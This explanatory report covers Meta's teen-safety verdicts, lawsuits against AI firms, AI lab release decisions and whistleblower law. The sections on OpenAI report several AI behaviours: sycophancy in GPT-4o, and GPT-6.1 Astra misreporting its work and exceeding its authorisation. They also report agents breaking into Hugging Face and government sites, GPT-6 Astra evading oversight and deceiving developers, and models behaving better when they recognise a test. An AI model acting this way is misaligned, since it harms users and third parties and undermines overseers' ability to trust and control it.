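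The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each. Biedscheid had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them, or who would have stayed away if it had. Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*, the state's lawyer had asked for at least $2 billion. That would have required 400,000 violations.

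Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim himself, and his August ruling identifies the documents he relied on. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". "Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 presentation that drew on nearly 80 of the company's own studies, described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain responsible for judgement is still developing. Another of its slides linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. An internal presentation from June 2023 reported that teenagers had worse experiences than adults and that the ranking of their content was "especially driven by engagement terms".

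These documents are good evidence that the company knew of the danger because they link it to the product's design. A company that has described both teenagers' weak impulse control and the features that bring them back can't easily claim it was unaware of the connection. A survey showing that teenagers feel bad is weaker evidence because it doesn't establish whether Instagram is responsible.

The ruling also cites an August 2022 presentation reporting that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. That is about six times the 3.1 percent Facebook once published as an upper bound, but the two figures cover different apps and ages and use different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that the problem grew.

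The documents on sexual exploitation vary more in quality. In June 2019 Meta tested what its system recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, and found that 26 percent of the recommended people were teenagers. The ruling gives no figure for other adults, so it is unclear how far this differed from the usual rate. But the same test found that the system recommended similar accounts to people who followed minors' accounts, which explains how an ordinary recommendation system could help a predator without anyone intending it to. The judge also cited an employee who said in a 2020 chat that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of violating connections between adults and minors. That is weaker evidence, because the ruling does not say how the employee got the number.

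Meta pointed to its public reports on how often users see content that breaks its rules. Biedscheid found them inadequate as a warning. They were hard to find, with no direct link from Meta's home page or sign-up screen. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, also testified that the reports measure Meta's performance against its own ability to detect problems, not how often users have bad experiences. Béjar had raised much the same objection with Meta's leaders in 2021.

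### Whether the platforms caused the harm

Judge Biedscheid relied mainly on outside experts to decide causation. Zachary Ward analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, and drew on published research. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 in the state had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. The judge found this reasonable. He gave less weight to Meta's experts, who said that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm.

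The one-in-ten figure is much less certain than it sounds. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate teenagers whom social media made depressed from those who turned to it because they were depressed, and the experiments on adults found small average effects. The figure also covers all social media, while the case was against Meta. But a civil court has to decide which account is more likely, even if scientists haven't established either. Biedscheid added that even without such percentages, the highly probable result of Meta's methods for maximising engagement was more anxiety, depression and lost sleep among teenagers.

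Meta had argued that a court can make a polluting factory clean up its emissions but can't close it or make it treat unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid adopted the analogy and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. He accepted that YouTube and TikTok have more daily teenage users than Instagram, and that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion (blackmail over intimate images). But he held Meta liable for a nuisance it had substantially helped to create.

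Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, and the rest pays for screening, prevention, referrals and evaluation. The judge shortened the state's proposed 15-year plan because it would have made Meta pay for harms that don't yet exist. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that he also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18, along with restrictions on AI chatbots and warnings on the platforms. The orders apply only to children in New Mexico and set no deadline.

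### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, K.G.M., said she had suffered anxiety and depression after using Instagram and YouTube throughout her childhood. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling. After several days of deliberation, the jurors found, by a vote of 10 to 2, that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to the ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

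K.G.M.'s lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. They had an interest in saying so, and jurors could also have found K.G.M. convincing or Zuckerberg unconvincing. Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app. YouTube said the jury had mistaken a streaming platform for a social media site.

A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta had appealed by July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that appeals might reduce the March verdicts or overturn them.

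Meta's share of the award is $4.2 million and Google's, as YouTube's owner, is $1.8 million. These sums are small for both companies, but if Meta paid $4.2 million in each of the 3,137 cases pending in the federal litigation, it would owe about $13 billion. Meta won't lose them all, and a school district's claim is very different from a teenager's, but the potential total helps explain why a company might settle after losing only a few cases. One of the next trials was to cover a Kentucky school district's claim that social media disrupts its classrooms. Four companies settled with the district for $27 million, so that case produced no finding about what they knew.

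### A $25 billion penalty for what Meta said

The largest penalty, $25 billion, came in a case that arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal rather than from concerns about teenagers. In that scandal, a political consulting firm obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. In September a second New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty in October.

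The penalty is so large mostly because of how the jury counted violations. It found 43,899,720 wilful violations, a number that reflects the statements and their expected audiences, as The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) explains. The state argued that Facebook had deceived New Mexico's entire population, and on some counts the jury found 2.1 million violations. At $5,000 per violation, one such count is worth $10.5 billion. The total was $219.5 billion before Mathew reduced it.

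In the child safety case, jurors counted only young people whose use of the platform depended on what Meta failed to tell them. The second penalty is 67 times as large as the first under the same statute, but that ratio does not measure how much worse the misconduct was.

According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), Meta's lawyer objected that the jury never found that any New Mexican had heard or seen the statements, or that the statements had harmed anyone. The company argued for no more than $3.4 billion and said that ten times as much would be unconstitutional. The objection is serious, and an appeal court may well cut the penalty, but in the meantime interest runs at 15 percent, or $3.75 billion for each year that the full amount stays unpaid.

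Both New Mexico juries punished Meta for deceiving people. A company can avoid such penalties by fixing its product, but it can also avoid many of them by making fewer safety claims and leaving the product as dangerous as before.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The federal case in Oakland combined claims about harmful design, deception and collecting data from children under 13. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's settlement with the 29 states in that case on 26 August, the day Meta announced it, according to Law360. Other states and territories joined, but *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) does not list Florida, Texas or New Mexico as participants. Meta denies wrongdoing. ABC News reports that the settlement also released Meta from future liability over Cambridge Analytica, so part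 of the money may have paid for protection from claims unrelated to teenagers.

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other major social media companies adopt comparable protections, the Washington Examiner reported. The average annual payment would be about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or about 0.85 percent with the additional $5 billion.

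Rossini (2026) notes in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that Meta told investors the settlement would not change its financial guidance beyond a single quarterly expense. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. On these figures, the settlement looks like a cost of doing business. The $942 million of child safety judgments in New Mexico also look like one, since they amount to less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

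Revenue from teenagers may be a better comparison than total revenue. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1 percent of Meta's revenue, or less than about $2 billion a year. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, at least 60 percent of that. A company that lost this much of its direct revenue from teenagers every time it ignored a danger to them would have a strong reason to stop, although direct revenue understates what teenagers are worth to Meta.

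Meta owes the guaranteed money whatever its researchers find next, so the payments alone give it no reason to act on a new finding. They affect its future decisions only if executives expect another lawsuit to succeed. The product terms don't depend on that expectation, and Rossini considers them more important than the money.

Only a parent will be able to lift a teenager's default two-hour daily limit or the block on overnight use. Meta must also hold back most notifications at night and during school hours, and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised and turn off autoplay. Meta must respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content, though it could still refuse to remove anything.

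Defaults that only a parent can change are a much bigger concession than the optional tools Meta used to offer. Most of those tools were turned on by fewer than 1 percent of users. The defaults also override growth teams that had opposed changes such as private accounts. Teenagers may still get around them by lying about their age or moving to another app. The settlement provides for an independent auditor to check compliance.

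The strictest terms depend partly on Meta's rivals. The daily limit and the overnight block last five years, and will be extended to ten, with tighter hours, only if YouTube and TikTok sign on. Rossini reports that the rivals would also have to make matching payments. They could easily refuse, since each would be paying to restrict its own product and might gain the teenagers whom Instagram turns away at midnight. If they refuse, Meta keeps the money that was conditional on their joining and faces looser limits. Meta would therefore have a financial reason to hope they refuse, unless it values equal restrictions on its competitors at more than the extra cost.

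The settlement also ended a trial while lawyers were still presenting evidence. Rossini notes that documents about Meta's research on young users and its lawyers' handling of the findings will now stay partly hidden.

### Suits against AI companies

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, which by then faced more than 20 lawsuits. In an 83-page complaint, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and alleges that it played a part in mass shootings and led some users to kill themselves (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, so evidence of what he knew and decided is especially important.

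California sued in November over a different kind of harm. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state says inadequate safeguards led to a foreseeable attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal warning would make a foreseeability claim much stronger, though the claim can succeed without one.

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed in January, relies on chatbot conversations and on at least one warning that reached the company. Newly unredacted passages allege that in 2025 its chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. In March of that year, a user emailed the company's help centre to report abusive replies, including one about suicide, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). That email doesn't show that any executive knew, but the company could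 hardly claim to be unaware of the general danger, because Megan Garcia had sued it the previous October over her son's death. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis.

The private suits differ in how much they need internal evidence. Adam Raine's parents could begin with their son's chat logs, which record what ChatGPT wrote but not what OpenAI knew about similar conversations. The Tumbler Ridge families need internal evidence much more, because they allege that OpenAI's staff had identified the danger.

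Outside testing could supply evidence that neither logs nor leaks provide. New Mexico did this with undercover accounts, and an investigator could just as easily pose as a distressed 14-year-old to a chatbot. But the test has to happen while the fault exists. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky describes and could not, but Character.AI had changed its safeguards in the meantime, so the failed test is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaved in 2025. Even a successful test can't prove that the company knew about the fault.

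Courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, Stan reports. The reason may be the third question in New Mexico's test, since it is hard to say that somebody else provided the information when the company's own model writes the reply to a user's prompt. Character.AI might have a slightly better argument than OpenAI because its users design many of the characters, but its model still composes each sentence they say. Without Section 230, chatbot companies have more reason to argue that the First Amendment protects their models' replies, or that those replies did not cause the harm.

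## Release decisions at AI laboratories

Unlike a social media company, which can't test posts its users haven't written yet, an AI laboratory can test how its chatbot behaves before the public uses it. The laboratory may therefore find a danger before anyone is hurt or customers get used to the product, when it should be easiest to act. Whether it acts depends partly on who can stop the launch. Most of the public detail concerns OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic or Google make these decisions.

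### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT's models in spring 2025. OpenAI started with a model trained on a large body of text and trained it further on examples of good replies. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The scores can reward accuracy, safety or popularity with users, and the balance between these affects how the finished model behaves.

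The new model then went through several checks:

| Check | What it examined | Could a bad result stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | OpenAI describes no fixed rule |
| Expert testers, in so-called vibe checks | How the model felt to use | No, the testers could only advise |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, but also replies about suicide and health | Yes |
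| Tests for invented facts and deception | How often the model misled people | Rarely, since OpenAI mainly used them to track progress |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | OpenAI describes no fixed rule |

The most capable models also faced tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which come under frontier safety frameworks.

In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote "we decided" and did not name who approved the launch. The New York Times reported, in an investigation republished by Khaleej Times, that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but did not report whether he had the final say.

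### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling people's anger and urging them to act on impulse.

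OpenAI had reasons to expect sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. In March, Sam Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to investigate. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company's release process still included no test for sycophancy.

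Engineers made many versions of the April update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

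The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be right if the team named the problem internally but the people deciding on the launch heard something vaguer. The finding would then have weakened as it was passed up, as some did at Meta, without any lawyer editing it. If the decision-makers did know about the channel, OpenAI's account understates the warning they received.

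OpenAI chose to launch HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured what users liked, and OpenAI had already trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A flattering model could do well on both. The ratings were one of several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

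Rare harms are hard to detect in any A/B test, and they barely change a vote on which version users prefer. Suppose 55 percent of users prefer a new version that seriously harms one user in 1,000. Even if every harmed user voted against it, its share would fall only to about 54.9 percent. Some harmed users might vote for it, because a person with a delusion may enjoy talking to a chatbot that confirms the delusion.

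Users immediately complained about GPT-4o's flattery. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. That version, called GG and released in late March, had a similar fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions.

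The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. The April update, HH, can't have contributed to all of these cases. Adam Raine, for example, died on 11 April, two weeks before it launched.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, improve how it measured whether models followed the Model Spec, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

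OpenAI has added tests. Its safety report on GPT-5 included scores for sycophancy, and in October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests for new models. After the Raine lawsuit, it admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and it later worked on this problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in difficult test conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. As with its earlier figure for unsafe replies, OpenAI gives no starting point, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

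OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use inside the company and release to the public, with safeguards at each stage. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had to pass "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", according to OpenAI's safety overview of the model. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what people want it to do. Testing before internal use matters because these models carry out long tasks on real computers as agents, and can cause damage before any customer sees them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to document a model's safety before they continue certain kinds of training.

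The promise to give testers' judgement more weight is harder to check. The best evidence would be OpenAI stopping a launch because experienced testers were uneasy about a model that users liked, but no such case is publicly known. There is also little public information about how often volunteers have tried models early.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are often a sign of usefulness, but HH also increased them, so they can't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering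 one.

### The study of heavy users

OpenAI received another warning in March 2025 from its first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. The study arose from concern about the new voice mode, which sighed, paused for breath and sounded flirtatious. External testers had told the voice mode "I'll miss you" when their work ended. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and spent a month following 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily.

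On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of the Times investigation. Voice mode made no difference to these outcomes. The researchers published the findings and considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but the idea lapsed amid doubts about the study's size and design.

Those doubts were partly justified. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to voice or text, but the participants decided how long to chat. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have chatted more. OpenAI could easily have investigated this by showing a break prompt to a random half of heavy users, comparing how long the two groups used ChatGPT and how they felt, and measuring how many found the prompt irritating. The company already ran randomized tests to choose between chatbots.

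In August 2025, more than four months after publishing the study, OpenAI introduced break reminders, a minor precaution. Outsiders could at least see this delay because OpenAI had published its finding, whereas Meta had stopped Project Mercury and kept the pilot results private.

### Sexual content in ChatGPT

OpenAI had dealt with emotional attachment to chatbots years before ChatGPT. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends, many of which had sexual conversations with users. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.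 Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, saying the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. The same month, OpenAI appointed a council of outside experts on well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that the experts' role is to advise and that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The experts could therefore object to a feature but not block it.

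In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its wellbeing advisors on a planned "adult mode", and they unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They thought that erotic conversations could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way in. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

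OpenAI went ahead with the work. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a narrower, text-only feature, but also a serious weakness in the company's age-estimation system, which at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, about 120,000 of every million minors assessed would have counted as adults, even if none had tried to deceive the system.

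In March 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's adult-content feature on hold indefinitely. Android Authority reported that the company had told the Financial Times it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. By then some employees had objected, and investors thought the risks were high for a feature that would bring in little business. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

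OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode, as its expert advisers had recommended, but it's unclear how much they influenced the decision. The company had continued with the plan for about two months after they objected. It was also dropping other projects, including its Sora video app that same week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). If investors had expected large profits from adult mode, the same advice might have had less effect.

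### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's rules for its chatbots show that a formal approval process doesn't guarantee a safe decision. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The document set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

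Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was genuine, but called the passages erroneous and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. A document this long could contain errors, especially if each department checked only its own part. But it also prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had evidently thought about what chatbots could say to children and drawn the line in the wrong place.

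The rules do not show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations. Later that month the company said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers and not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Meta removed the passages within days of a reporter asking about them, so technical difficulty can't explain why they had stayed in the document until then.

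### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse in two areas of alignment. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing tasks without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. If asked to tidy a folder of files, a model with both faults might delete files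 from another folder and then report that it had touched only the first.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had a commercial cost. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

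The delay also came at a time of intense outside pressure. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of growing risk.

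Holding back GPT-6.1 didn't protect anyone from GPT-6 Astra, which stayed available. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September while conceding that it sometimes tried to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Jackson also cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Among other things, it invented identities to deceive software developers.

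Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests that OpenAI's release standard was at least partly relative. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one prevents decline but allows the last one's faults to remain. OpenAI planned to keep working from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Evidence of a problem | Could the people warning block the decision? | Outcome |
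|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' impressions, against good user data | No | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
| Break prompts | A study whose design colleagues doubted | No | Introduced months later |
| Sexual content in ChatGPT | Experts' unanimous advice and a 12% error rate in age checks | The experts could not | On hold since March 2026 |
| Meta's chatbot rules | The text of the rules | The departments approving the rules presumably could | Passages removed after a reporter's questions |
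| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on alignment tests | OpenAI had a blocking evaluation for such models | Held back |

A defined test probably helped with GPT-6.1. In April 2025, testers had only a feeling to set against figures showing that users liked HH. In September 2026, anyone who wanted to launch GPT-6.1 had to explain away poor results on tests that OpenAI had chosen. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before HH, but without a test it had little effect on that release.

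The nature of the fault may matter even more. Flattery made people use ChatGPT more, at least during the A/B test, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to underrate the problem. A model that falsely reports finishing a job is a worse product for the businesses that pay for agents, and one that enters other organisations' computers can lead to legal action against its developer. OpenAI's safety and commercial interests therefore overlapped much more with GPT-6.1 than with HH. Its decision shows that it will delay a model that is unreliable at work, but is weaker evidence that it would delay a harmful model that is popular with users.

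The delay also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because its current models were new and it already had more demand than it could serve. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and that OpenAI had just added the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that high demand for Astra had left OpenAI short of computing capacity, so it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

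Legal pressure had grown too. OpenAI released HH before the Raine family sued, and many other lawsuits had followed by the time it held back GPT-6.1. Competition was strong both times, so it can't easily explain why OpenAI released one model and held back the other. The new tests, the lawsuits and the incidents with agents all came between the two decisions, and one comparison can't show which mattered most.

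### How laboratories compare with social platforms

OpenAI tests a model for more kinds of harm before release than Meta appears to have done for a typical change to Instagram, and it publishes more of the results. It published the MIT study, an explanation of its mistake with GPT-4o and estimates of how many users were in distress, though it chose which results to release. Outsiders can also test a chatbot themselves, as the UK institute did, but they can't easily rerun Instagram's recommendations for millions of teenagers.

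Laboratories replace their products quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, so a laboratory that waited to measure it would still be studying one model when the next was ready. The MIT study collected its data in autumn 2024 and appeared in March 2025, the month that OpenAI released GG. Colleagues who doubted the study could have objected that it described older versions of the chatbot.

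Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the problem that models may recognise a test and so behave better in it than in real use. The UK institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The model still attacked, including targets it had described as real.

Rivalry gives laboratories a reason to cut testing short even when they would all prefer to test for longer. Suppose another week of tests has a 5 percent chance of finding a fault that would cost the company 100 if it launched the model with that fault. The extra week is then worth 5 to the company. The company gains by waiting if the delay costs 2, but by launching if a competitor is about to launch and the delay would cost 8. If the fault would do 400 of harm in total, including the company's own loss, the extra week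 is worth 20 to society as a whole, and the public would want the company to wait in both cases.

If the competitor waits too, neither loses customers to the other and the cost of delay may fall back to 2. This is the best argument for a joint pause, which Altman discussed at a staff meeting in September 2026. Siddiqui reported that agreement with rivals might be difficult. Each laboratory would gain by breaking an agreement that the others kept, and outsiders can't easily see how much testing a laboratory has done or whether it has stopped training.

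A government can slow a release without such an agreement. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, approving access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. He thinks OpenAI made the right choice about GPT-6.1, but that the public shouldn't have to rely on a company to choose the same way when its competitors may not.

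## What protects employees who disclose findings

When a company rejects a warning, the employee who gave it can raise it again, go to the board, resign, report to a regulator or talk to the press. US law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that companies find in their own products are legal.

| Choice | What US law protects | What the employee risks |
|---|---|---|
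| Press again internally | Reports of suspected lawbreaking, in California and some other states | Losing influence, or losing the job for some other stated reason |
| Go to the board | Probably the same as other internal reports | Directors may side with the executives |
| Resign | The right to leave, but no right to severance pay | Salary, unvested shares and pressure to sign an exit agreement |
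| Go to a regulator | Reports of lawbreaking, and in a few cases of danger | A long wait, and a regulator that may have no power to act |
| Go to the press | Very little for private-sector employees | Dismissal and a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality |

Pressing a concern again can be risky even for senior staff. The opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if she could prove retaliation, California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe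 she was reporting a legal violation.

Employees can appeal to the board, which can overrule an executive. An appeal is less useful at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

### Why whistleblowers talk about investors

US securities law protects and rewards whistleblowers unusually well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money, and an employee whose company retaliates can sue for double back pay. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the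 SEC, so an employee who tells only her manager can't rely on it.

The SEC doesn't regulate product safety, so a whistleblower has to connect the danger to something the company told investors. Suppose a study finds that an app makes many teenagers feel worse. If the company has assured shareholders that the app is good for teenagers, the study may be evidence of fraud. If the company has said nothing about the subject, or has listed the danger among its business risks, the SEC may have nothing to pursue. This is why Frances Haugen's complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors.

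Securities law therefore works best against companies that exaggerate their safety, and poorly against an AI laboratory that openly warns its technology could be dangerous. Private companies can also commit securities fraud, and the SEC accepts tips about them, but Sarbanes-Oxley's employment protections mainly cover listed companies and their contractors.

### California's protection for reports of danger

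Sayidali and colleagues explain that a federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. New York is an exception, and its law covers reports of significant harm to even one person.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. It applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models and gives the broadest rights to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text published by FindLaw, she may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's transparency rules for these companies. The law protects her if she tells the state attorney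 general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate, but not if she tells a journalist.

SB 53 does not make clear which employees it covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the law could cover everyone who works on information security or only the people assigned to catastrophic risks, depending on how broadly it is read. It generally does not cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered more people, and that the bill's sponsor later could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

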